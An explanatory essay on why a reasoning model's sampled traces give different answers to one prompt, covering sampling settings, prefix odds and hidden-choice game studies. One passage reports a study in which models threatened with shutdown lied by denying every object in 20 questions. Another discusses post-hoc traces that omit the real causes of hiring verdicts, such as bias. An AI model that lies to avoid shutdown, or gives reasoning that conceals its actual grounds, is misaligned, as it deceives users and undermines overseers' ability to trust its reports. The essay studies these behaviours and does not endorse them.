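# Settled answer or settled answer distribution: what disagreement between sampled reasoning traces shows

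## How does a reasoning model come to give different answers to the same prompt?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace (trace for short), before it gives a final answer. When such a model gets the same prompt many times, its final answers often differ, and the disagreement among them is the prompt's spread. It is harder than it looks to tell from the spread what state the model was in before it began to reason. Most of the evidence comes from small and medium-sized open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

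Models often give different answers to the same prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 50 two-sided disputes, distilled from US appeal court cases, 20 times each. In 14 of the 50, o1 found for one party in some runs and for the other party in the rest. Newer models vary too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models. The most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still averaged 2.3 distinct sequences of behaviour on identical inputs. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly asked eight frontier models to summarise the same customer feedback. When Claude Opus 4.8 summarised 1,000 records, two runs differed by an average of 0.765 on a scale from 0 (the same themes) to 1 (no matching themes). An open-ended summary leaves far more room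 for variation than a yes/no question, so that figure is a poor guide to how often a single verdict would flip.

Suppose an employer gives a model a job description and a CV, asks whether to invite the applicant to interview, and runs the prompt 100 times. Seventy runs end in "yes" and 30 in "no". This situation is ordinary. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran similar hiring prompts 100 times each on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and selected eight that produced mixed answers. On those eight, the model answered "yes" 46.3% of the time on average.

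### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the process. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. Because each draw affects the ones after it, a small early difference can lead to very different text in two runs of the same prompt.

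The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If every token in a 1,000-token trace had a probability of 0.9, the chance of getting exactly that trace again would be below one in 10^45. Practically all of the employer's 100 traces will therefore be unique, even among the 70 that agree on the verdict.

A neural network with many layers turns the text into probabilities for the next token. At each token, every layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, stress that the text so far fully determines the activations, so the random draw of tokens is the only source of chance. All 100 runs of the hiring prompt start with the same activations and diverge at the first token where the draws differ.

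The model generates the final answer in the same loop as the trace, and the network has no separate component that determines the answer once the reasoning is finished. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) split each output into a trace z and a final answer a at the marker that closes the reasoning, and they call this split a parsing convention.

### Temperature and top-p

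Two settings control how much chance enters at each draw. The network's last layer gives every candidate token a raw score, or logit, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a divisor:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Take three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token A (score 2) | Token B (score 1) | Token C (score 0) |
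|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and raising it flattens it, but the order of the candidates never changes. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) illustrates the effect of temperature with a request for an unconventional cat name. At 0.2 a model kept returning versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", and at 1.4 it also produced "Zorblax".

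Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should remove all variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three 2024 models on 500 legal questions with the temperature set to 0. The share of questions on which a model gave conflicting verdicts ranged from 10.6% (Claude 3.5) to 50.4% (Gemini 1.5). They suspect rounding differences, since servers may add the same numbers in a different order from one call to the next, but they could not check this inside proprietary systems.

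Top-p, or nucleus, sampling excludes the less likely tokens. It comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which reported that sampling from the full distribution produces poor text and that a small part of the vocabulary usually holds nearly all the probability. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) defines the method as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, setting the rest to zero, and rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to 1. In the row for T = 1, tokens A and B together have a probability of 0.910, so p = 0.9 drops C and rescales A to 0.731 and B to 0.269. Temperature also affects which tokens top-p keeps. If the software applies a temperature of 0.5 first and then a top-p of 0.85, token A alone exceeds the threshold, so the choice at that step is no longer random.

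Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in their blackmail experiments. Some closed models no longer let users choose these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both, and a user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only a temperature of 1. Bagal and colleagues used each provider's defaults because the interfaces offered no common control. Experiments that vary the temperature are therefore easier to run on open-weight models.

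### The answer distribution and the prefix odds

The answer distribution is the probability of each final answer given the prompt, the model and the sampling settings, averaged over all the traces the model could write. In the notation of Arzhantsev and colleagues, with x for the prompt, it is a sum over traces:

m(a | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing trace z, and the second is the probability of answer a given that trace. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The employer's 70 and 30 are a fairly rough estimate of this kind, because 70 in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true probability of "yes" from about 0.60 to 0.78.

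*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that uses such tallies to choose an answer. It samples many traces and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This raised accuracy on all four models in the study. On the hiring prompt, the method would return "yes" and discard the 30 dissenting runs, which are the ones this section tries to explain.

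A model's answer at temperature 0 may not be its most probable answer, because temperature acts on tokens and affects answers only indirectly. Suppose that a trace for the hiring prompt can open in four ways, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and that the first opening always leads to "no" while the other three always lead to "yes". Sampling at temperature 1 then gives "yes" 70% of the time, but greedy decoding (temperature 0) always takes the most likely opening and so always returns "no".

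The prefix odds, p_k, are the distribution of answers once the first k tokens of a trace are fixed, so p_0 is the answer distribution before any reasoning. Prefix resampling estimates p_k by keeping the first k tokens, generating the rest of the trace many times, and counting the answers. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this method for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each token of one response, they swapped in the probable alternatives and sampled a batch of completions from each.

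Suppose one of the employer's traces begins by praising the applicant's six years on a help desk, and 85 of 100 continuations from its fiftieth token end in "yes". For that trace, p_50 is about 0.85. Another trace begins by calling the applicant overqualified, and its p_50 is 0.40. If two thirds of all traces open like the first and one third like the second, the average is 0.70, which equals p_0. By the law of total probability, the prefix odds at any depth, averaged over all openings in proportion to how often they occur, must equal the odds at the start. The odds can rise or fall along individual traces as long as these changes average to zero across all traces.

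By the end of a trace, the probability of a particular verdict is usually nearly 1 or nearly 0, because the text so far almost determines the verdict. In the employer's runs, the probability started at 0.70, then rose to 1 in 70 runs and fell to 0 in 30. The draw is the point or points at which random sampling turned the initial probability into one answer. It might be a single token near the beginning or a long series of small shifts.

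### Deciding before reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether a reasoning model decides on its answer after thinking or before. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call the second possibility post-hoc reasoning. The model's answer is determined before the trace begins, and they call it the pre-committed answer. Researchers take this possibility seriously partly because they can often predict a model's answer from its activations before it has written any reasoning.

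Post-hoc reasoning can mislead people who read the trace to learn why the model answered as it did, even if every statement in it is true. Cox and colleagues point out that it may be harmless when the answer in place beforehand was right. But text is much easier to audit than activations, so people often look to traces for the reasons behind a model's behaviour. Suppose that the employer's model rejects an applicant and the trace cites a missing certificate. The applicant learns something useful if that sentence helped to produce the rejection. But if the answer was in place before the trace was written, the real cause may be something the trace leaves out. Macar and colleagues note that traces virtually never mention biases by ethnicity and gender in such evaluations.

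*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) uses a prompt in which the user wants to wash a car, says the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to be there. With no further instructions, Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 85% of runs at temperature 0.7, and it also recommended walking under greedy decoding. One trace, from a run with extra instructions, mentioned the question of where the car might be parked without settling it. Jo interprets this to mean that the answer came first and the reasoning served to justify it. The error rate alone can't establish that, because a model might also reason its way to the same mistake in each run. A separate measure of whether the answer preceded the reasoning failed Jo's validation check, and Jo left it out of the paper's claims.

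The spread of answers seems to offer an easier way to tell whether a model had settled on an answer before it began to reason. Consider the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and finally names the object. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues take this to show that it never had one in mind. Applied to the hiring prompt, the argument would be that if the model had settled on a verdict beforehand, all 100 runs would have reported it. On this argument, the 70 to 30 split shows that nothing was settled and that the reasoning must have decided the verdict in each run. The traces can also seem to support this reading. When a legal expert compared opposite rulings by the same model in Blair-Stanek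 and Van Durme's data, the expert found that none of the analyses was unsound and that they differed in how much weight they gave the arguments.

We can compare three accounts of how a model reaches its answer. On the settled answer account, the model has one particular answer before it starts reasoning. In the strict form of this account, every run gives that answer; in the noisy form, sampling sometimes leads a run to a different answer. On the settled distribution account, the model's state before reasoning fixes the odds of each answer, and sampling picks one without the reasoning changing those odds. On the third account, the answer forms during reasoning, and the content of the trace determines it.

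Besides prefix resampling, researchers use probes, steering and transplants to help tell these accounts apart. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In a transplant, an experimenter places reasoning text from one prompt or model into another and records the answers that follow.

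## What does disagreement between samples rule out?

The argument from spread assumes that if the employer's model had already settled on an answer, all 100 runs would have given that answer. How much follows from this assumption depends on what can differ between two runs before either has produced a word.

### Every run starts in the same state

All 100 runs of the hiring prompt start with the same activations, apart from small rounding differences between servers, because the only random step is when the software draws a token. Shkolnikov points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that a difference that first appears at such a draw can't show that the model held different hidden choices beforehand.

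*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a deployed assistant could store a decision other than in its activations. All users share the same parameters, which don't change during use. Servers also keep a key-value cache of intermediate results to avoid recomputing earlier text, but its contents are a function of the tokens and the parameters. A decision that the model never writes down therefore leaves nothing in the hardware to distinguish one run from another.

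So whatever is settled before the first token is sampled is the same in every run. The employer's result therefore can't mean that the model had already settled on inviting the applicant in 70 runs and on not inviting them in the other 30, and the same is true of any other split. This argument requires the prompts to match exactly. A chat product that inserts the time of day or notes from earlier conversations gives the model a different prompt each time.

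### What the mutual information formula covers

Jahrens and Martinetz put the same argument into a formula. They imagine a user who asks a chatbot to think of rock, paper or scissors without saying which. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. If a choice existed at that point, they reason, then knowing the model's internal state would make the reply easier to predict than knowing the conversation alone. Information theory measures this gain as conditional mutual information. With H for entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits, it is

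I(State; Output | Input) = H(Output | Input) − H(Output | Input, State)

The first term is the uncertainty about the output given the input, and the second is the uncertainty given both the input and the state. The state is a function of the input, State = f(Input), so also knowing the state doesn't reduce the uncertainty. The two terms are therefore equal, and their difference is 0.

If the output is the employer's verdict, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, each term is about 0.88 bits and the difference is 0. If the model answered "yes" every time, both terms and their difference would be 0. The formula therefore holds equally for a model whose answer is settled and for one with no preference. It rules out differences between runs of one prompt, but it does not measure how strongly their shared state favours an answer. Before sampling begins, a probe cannot tell the 70 "yes" runs of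 a single prompt from the 30 "no" runs, though it can still predict answers well across many different prompts.

Jahrens and Martinetz go further and conclude that language models cannot think. They define a thought as something hidden in the model that affects how likely each output is and that the input does not fully determine. A state that the input fully determines cannot contain a thought in this sense, so the conclusion follows from the definition. By the same definition, a network that multiplied 17 by 24 within its layers would not be thinking, because the same input always leads to the same product. They exclude whatever the input fully determines in order to separate thoughts from reflexes, biases and character traits. That aim is reasonable, but the definition also excludes any decision that the model reaches for reasons contained in the prompt.

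They add that dropping the condition would not help, because training would still keep the output probabilities from collapsing onto one option. A model trained on text by many people learns to predict the range of continuations those people might have written, so it should give rock, paper and scissors in roughly the proportions in which people choose them. That is plausible for a model that has only had this first stage of training, but later training can concentrate the choice considerably. In an example from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked 53 in all four runs of a prompt asking for a number between 1 and 100.

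Jahrens and Martinetz allow an exception for inputs that lead the model to a specific decision, and a maths problem or a one-sided CV could be such an input. They also accept that a hidden chain of thought lets the model choose one option and build on it. Once two runs have sampled different tokens, they have different inputs and can be in different states, so the formula restricts a reasoning model only before its trace begins. As a remedy, they propose feeding the model a random vector at the start of each conversation and training it to tie its choices to that vector. Two runs of one prompt could then start with different decisions, and the identical-state argument would no longer apply.

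### Three accounts of the same 100 runs

The strict form of the settled answer account predicts 100 "yes" answers. The employer got 30 "no" answers, and a single one is enough to refute the account, provided that it is genuine and not, say, the product of a trace that hit a length limit.

Under the noisy form, an occasional sampled token derails a trace that was heading for "yes", and even a tiny risk at each token can make the answers disagree often. If a trace runs to 1,000 tokens and each token has a 1 in 2,800 chance of derailing it for good, about 30% of runs will end in "no".

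Shkolnikov demonstrated the last step of such a process in two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each prompt contained a 20-line equipment log and a yes-or-no question, such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. Shkolnikov measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before any sampling. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one in five sampled responses was false. Sampling could produce a false response even when the model ranked the true answer higher. The models answered without reasoning first, so the test doesn't show how often one odd token early in a long trace changes the final answer.

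According to the settled distribution account, the samples split because of a random draw that the reasoning does not affect. For instance, the model might have a 0.70 chance of drawing an opening phrase that leads to "yes" and a 0.30 chance of drawing one that leads to "no". The later points about help-desk experience or missing certificates would not influence the verdict.

An answer that forms during reasoning can give the same odds. Suppose each trace contains three considerations, each independently favourable with probability 0.64, and the verdict is favourable if at least two of them are. The chance of a favourable verdict is then 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 + 0.64³, or about 0.70.

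| Account | What the state before reasoning fixes | Source of the 30 "no" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Settled answer, strict | "Yes", always carried out | None possible |
| Settled answer, noisy | "Yes", usually carried out | Draws that derail a trace |
| Settled distribution | Odds of 0.70 and 0.30 | A draw that the reasoning does not influence |
| Answer formed during reasoning | Which considerations are likely to come up | Traces whose considerations favour "no" |

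With the numbers chosen here, the probability of "yes" is 0.70 on each of the last three accounts, so the employer's exact result, 70 out of 100, has the same probability on each, about 0.087. Evidence that is equally probable on rival hypotheses gives no reason to favour one over another. The employer therefore learns that the strict form is false, but learns nothing about which of the others is true.

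The split between answers would tell us more if we knew how often sampling derails a trace. If derailment is rare, a 97 to 3 split fits a settled answer with sampling noise much better than a 70 to 30 split does, and at 50 to 50 it is hard to say which answer the model would have settled on. Measuring the derailment rate would require experiments inside the traces.

### Why unanimity proves little

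Suppose that all 100 runs end in "yes". That result is consistent with a strict settled answer, but also with an answer that forms afresh in every trace. A model asked for 47 × 86 + 1,319 might have no answer in its activations when it starts. In every run, it can write out the multiplication, get 4,042, add 1,319 and reach 5,361. The traces agree because the arithmetic has only one correct result. Similarly, if a hiring prompt includes a job that requires a driving licence and a CV stating that the applicant has none, the model may come across the problem in every trace and reject the applicant because of it.

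Sampling settings can also make all samples agree. Shkolnikov tested 480 states per model, and under the settings used, the false answer could be sampled in only 123 of them for Gemma and 31 for Qwen. In the rest, resampling could never have produced the false answer, even where the model gave it some probability. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it always picks the most likely token, so resampling never shows an alternative.

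Llama's four 53s are harder to attribute to reasoning, since no calculation leads from the prompt to 53. The model seems to have a strong default, which comes close to a settled answer. But the default depends on training, and the same model answered 53, 73, 67 and 53 after further training that rewarded variety. Four runs is also a very small sample.

### How many runs are enough

One standard way to put a 95% interval around a tally, the Agresti–Coull method, adds 1.92 imaginary runs to each side of the tally and then applies the usual formula. For k "yes" answers in n runs:

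n′ = n + 3.84, p′ = (k + 1.92) / n′, interval = p′ ± 1.96 × √(p′(1 − p′) / n′)

If 14 of 20 runs give "yes", p′ is 0.668 and the margin is 0.189, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. Because that range extends below 50%, the result doesn't establish that "yes" is the more common answer.

When all n runs agree, they may still have missed another answer. If that answer has probability q in each run, the chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest probability the answer could have without being more than 95% likely to appear at least once.

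| Result | What it allows at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 "yes" | "Yes" between 48% and 86% of the time |
| 70 of 100 "yes" | "Yes" between 60% and 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 "yes" | "Yes" between 67% and 73% |
| 4 of 4 the same | Other answers up to 53% of the time |
| 20 of 20 the same | Other answers up to 14% |
| 100 of 100 the same | Other answers up to 3% |

In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal study, o1 gave the same verdict in all 20 runs on 36 of the 50 disputes. Some of those 36 may well have had a minority verdict that did not come up. If a model gives the opposite verdict 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs.

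Comparing two conditions requires even more runs. With 100 runs in each condition and shares near 70%, the shares have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This applies to any experiment that tests whether changing the prompt, the activations or the trace shifts the odds.

### Games with a hidden choice

The rock-paper-scissors example is one of a family of tests in which a model writes that it has made a secret choice. An experimenter saves the conversation just before the reveal and continues several copies separately. If the saved state contains a definite choice, every copy should give the same one. Jahrens and Martinetz show three continuations of one ChatGPT-4 conversation in which the assistant made different choices after writing that it had already decided. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects still possible in a game of 20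 questions as being in superposition, with each answer ruling some of them out. They add that the model could easily overcome the problem by recording an object in a monologue hidden from the user.

Shkolnikov ran a controlled version in which the prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter's software inserted "DONE" itself, so every game reached the same state with the same text. The probabilities for the later reveal were spread across the ten options. When the text did contain a choice, the models' answers consistently matched it. In a second condition, the instructions also stated that the secret choice was option 8, and about 99.9% of the probability fell on that option. When Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and added the result to the conversation, later answers matched that pick in about 99% of branches.

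This helps interpret an earlier experiment. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had one model secretly pick one of ten numbers or ten entities, then had another ask yes/no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, which item it had picked. The reply changed on 17% to 100% of turns in the number game, depending on the model, and on 11% to 38% in the entity game. They describe this as drift in the model's internal belief. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it, so sampling in the answers can't explain the changes for most models.

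Shkolnikov offers a simpler explanation, that there was no selection to drift away from. Each new question adds text, which puts the model in a new state that may favour another option. When Shkolnikov repeated the procedure without an established choice, the answers changed much as they had for Luo and colleagues. With a choice written into the prompt, the answers almost stopped changing. This comparison used only one list of ten options and one target, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

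Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether a model's choice of secret stays the same across different questions. The model hosted hangman in one task and played a patient with a hidden medical condition in the other. After four turns, they copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was one particular candidate, out of five that all fitted the conversation so far. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed, rejected the other four candidates, and had not given the secret away earlier. They ran each combination of model and task 50 times at a temperature of 0.3, both as a plain chat and with the model's private reasoning from earlier turns kept in its input.

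| Model | Hangman, plain chat | Hangman, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, plain chat | Diagnosis, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

Qwen3 32B probably scored low on diagnosis for a different reason, since it tended to name the condition openly during the game. In hangman, keeping the reasoning between turns made a very large difference for all four models. A reasoning model can choose a word in its trace, but many chat systems delete the trace after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues observed this in Gemini 3. On the first turn, the secret word in its reasoning summary was "GALAXY". On the next turn, when the user asked for the letter A, the word in the summary was "JUNGLE", and Gemini 3 concluded there that the guess was wrong.

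They also give a proof that a chat agent without private memory cannot both leave its secret open in the visible conversation and answer consistently with a fixed secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits two words, and the next guess requires a different reply for each. The agent's reply probabilities depend only on the conversation, so they are the same whichever word is the secret and can't match both required replies.

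The proof covers only secrets that vary from game to game. An agent that always used "planet" could answer every guess correctly from the conversation and its own parameters, and a player who saw only one game would still have many possible words to consider. This agent would have a strict settled answer, which is the only kind of prior decision that the identical-state argument doesn't rule out.

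When asked to reveal their secrets, the models in the study tended to return to a few favourites. GPT-OSS 120B had the strongest preference, for "planet", and in the diagnosis task both it and Qwen3 235B often chose sarcoidosis. Yet in plain chat GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of its hangman games, and it often confirmed several candidates in separate copies of the same game. A model can therefore have a strong default when asked to name a word and still not use that word to answer other questions, so repeating the reveal would measure only the default.

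Some of the games don't test whether a model can hold a hidden choice. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a similar branching procedure in games of 20 questions and counted how often a model denied every remaining object. With neutral instructions, none of the three models did. When the instructions threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did. But the required format made the model write down its selected object on every turn, so the denials contradicted a written choice and are not evidence about whether a model can hold an unwritten one.

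Consistent play is not evidence of a hidden choice either. Kocakir and Ugurdag analysed Bulls and Cows, in which one player has a secret five-digit number and scores the other's guesses by how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. They simulated a host with no secret. For each guess, this host randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier scores and answers as if that number were the secret. Any game is exactly as likely with this host as with one that picks a number at random at the start. In 300 simulated games with each host, the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a model picks a secret word in a game of 20 questions and loses if its answers contradict one another. A model could get a perfect score without ever picking a word.

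In practice, improvising this well is hard. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. It said in each game that it had picked a number, but by the seventh turn at the latest, no number fitted its scores. In one game, only 73685 fitted its first six scores, but it then scored that guess as having just two correct digits. It named a number at the end of four games, and none of the four fitted its scores. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, using number guessing, a yes/no game and a mathematical magic trick.

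### From secret numbers to reasoning traces

The identical-state argument applies to a reasoning trace just as it does to a game, so no run has a decision of its own before the first sampled token. The 99% figure from Shkolnikov's experiment is also suggestive. Once a sampled choice enters the text, the model's later states depend on it. If one of the employer's traces happens to call the applicant overqualified in its second sentence, that sentence could fix the run's answer as "no" long before the verdict appears. As with Kocakir and Ugurdag's improvising host, a smooth argument towards a verdict is no evidence that the verdict was in place at the beginning.

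However, the games are a poor guide to how strongly a model favours an answer before it reasons about a real question. Nothing in the prompt makes option 8 better than option 3, so we should expect a wide spread from a model that follows the instructions. A job description and a CV contain reasons for preferring one verdict, and the activations at the end of such a prompt may already make that verdict much more likely. Even arbitrary choices are far from uniform. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models most often choose 7 when choosing from ten numbers, and with 30 numbers the most common choice was 17 in 14 of 33 test conditions.

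The games also lack the written record that a reasoning trace provides. The hangman host fails mainly because it has nowhere to write the word down, and it recovers when the software keeps its private reasoning. A model working on the hiring prompt can write at length before it answers, without questions that might push it from one option to another. Its trace could record a choice an early draw already made, as the hidden monologue would in 20 questions, or it could contain reasoning that changes which verdict is likely. There is nothing to reason about in a game of "think of a number", so the games can show that a single draw can pick an answer from fixed odds, but not how often verdicts on real questions are reached that way.

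## When is "the model has settled a distribution" more than a truism?

On the settled distribution account, the employer's model begins every run with a 0.70 chance of "yes" and a 0.30 chance of "no", and sampling picks one of them. One objection is that every model has fixed odds for every prompt, because the model, the prompt and the sampling settings together determine the probability of each trace, and therefore of each answer. If "settled" only means that these odds exist before the run begins, then a distribution is always settled and no experiment could show otherwise.

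### The weak sense of "settled"

The objection is right about the weak sense. p_0 is an average over whole traces, so it already includes the effects of the reasoning. Suppose a model works out 47 × 86 + 1,319 in its trace and gets it right in 98% of runs. Then p_0 for the answer 5,361 is 0.98, even if nothing in the activations corresponds to that number until the model has done the multiplication.

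Researchers were estimating distributions like this before reasoning models existed. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, gave the language model GPT-2 sentence openings such as "The employees understood the contract". Here "the contract" could be the object of "understood" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the contract would be changed very soon". They sampled 100 completions of each opening and counted how many followed each reading. GPT-2 usually produced a mixture, and they concluded that it can track several readings at once. But the counts would look the same if nothing in GPT-2 represented either reading until it sampled the next word.

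The odds also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) notes that a language model assigns probabilities to responses in any context, and does not claim that they reveal the model's "true belief". If moving the education section to the top of the CV changed the employer's 0.70 to 0.55, both distributions would be settled in the weak sense.

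### Four claims that could be false

A defender of the settled distribution account therefore needs a stronger claim, such as that the activations at the end of the prompt encode the odds. Anyone could estimate p_0 from those activations by generating thousands of traces from them, so the claim has content only if a simple readout can recover the odds without running the reasoning.

Another candidate is that the content of the trace does not change the odds. This needs care too, because the prefix odds have to end near 1 or 0 on every account. Let d be the outcome of the draw, for instance an opening phrase, and let c be whatever the rest of the trace contains about the applicant. The claim is that an experimenter could replace c with different considerations and find that

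P(yes | d, c) = P(yes | d)

A defender might also claim that editing the model's activations before it reasons shifts the odds of each answer, or that those odds are the same whether the model answers immediately or reasons first.

| Claim | What would count against it | Could it also hold if the answer forms during reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| A simple readout recovers the odds | The readout fails on new prompts | Yes, if the state indicates which considerations are likely to come up |
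| The content of the trace does not change the odds | New considerations change the verdict while the draw stays the same | No |
| Editing the state shifts the odds | Edits leave the shares of "yes" and "no" as they were | Yes, if the edit changes which considerations come up |
| Answering at once gives the same odds | The shares differ | Yes, for example on questions easy enough to get right both ways |

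The defender needs the claim about content. If different considerations would have led to a different verdict, then the reasoning produced the verdict, however well a probe predicted it. The defender also needs some version of the encoding claim, because if the reasoning does not produce the 0.70, the starting state has to. A linear probe might still miss it, since the odds could be present only in the probabilities of a few opening phrases.

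The editing claim is weaker evidence than it looks. A steering vector that raises the share of "yes" answers from 70% to 90% may have shifted stored odds, or it may have made the model more likely to mention the applicant's strengths.

The claim about answering at once also assumes that telling the model to skip the reasoning leaves its state otherwise unchanged. Matching shares are informative mainly when the odds are intermediate and the shares match across many prompts. In the car-wash test, Jo found identical error rates with and without reasoning in three of five prompt conditions, but all the rates were between 85% and 100%. Small differences are also hard to rule out. The model described earlier weighs three considerations, each favourable with probability 0.64, and says "yes" if at least two are favourable. If it had to answer after only one, it would say "yes" 64% of the time instead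 of 70%. An experimenter would need about 960 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A probe that can read a model's leaning toward an answer from its activations does not establish that an experimenter can control the answer through the same activations. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer simple arithmetic questions in a fixed format that put the verdict last. At each point before the verdict, they computed how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as a continuation. Simple readouts recovered this score closely from the activations, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, although readouts trained on some versions of the task did worse on others. Steering shifted the score but did not reliably change the answer the model went on to write.

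### Why the average curve is always flat

An experimenter can't test whether reasoning changes the odds by using prefix resampling to estimate the odds at many depths, averaging them over many traces and checking whether the average moves. The following derivation explains why. It applies standard probability to the employer's prompt and is not a published finding about how models decide.

The law of total probability, which keeps the average of the prefix odds at p_0, also applies at every single token. With p_k as the probability of "yes", the present odds are the average of the next odds, weighted by the probability of each candidate token t:

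p_k = Σ_t π(t | first k tokens) · p_{k+1}(t)

The expected value of the next prefix odds equals the current odds. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The property holds from every prefix, so if a trace has reached 0.40, the odds across its possible continuations average 0.40 at every later depth.

The derivation holds however the model reaches its answer. The average curve for the employer's prompt is a horizontal line at 0.70 whether sampling derails a settled answer, a random draw picks the verdict, or the model weighs every line of the CV. A flat line therefore confirms only that the experimenter sampled correctly, and isn't evidence that reasoning leaves the odds unchanged.

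The equality holds only if the sampling settings stay the same. If the experimenter generates the original traces at temperature 0 and the continuations at 0.7, the average can drift for that reason alone. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* by using the same settings for both when they estimated the prefix odds of sixteen open-weight models. Greedy decoding throughout gives a constant curve at 0 or 1, since every continuation repeats the original text. Zhang and colleagues call this a tautology and warn against treating it as early commitment.

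Sorting traces by their outcome also produces a slope. Suppose the first sentence of the employer's traces moves the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to either 0.90 or 0.50, with equal chance. Traces that reach 0.90 make up 64% of the "yes" runs but only 17% of the "no" runs. After one sentence, the average probability is about 0.76 among the "yes" runs and 0.57 among the "no" runs, even though the overall average stays at 0.70.

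Published curves often have this form. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a small grid world. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the final quarter. We should expect some rise on any account, because the curve tracks whichever move the model ended up choosing.

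Another difference is that a forced choice measures what the model would answer if it had to stop there, while prefix odds measure how often it will give each answer once it has finished. In the multiplication example, the prefix odds of 5,361 are 0.98 from the start, but the forced-choice probability could be close to 0 until the model has done most of the arithmetic. Forced-choice probabilities can therefore rise on average without violating the laws of probability.

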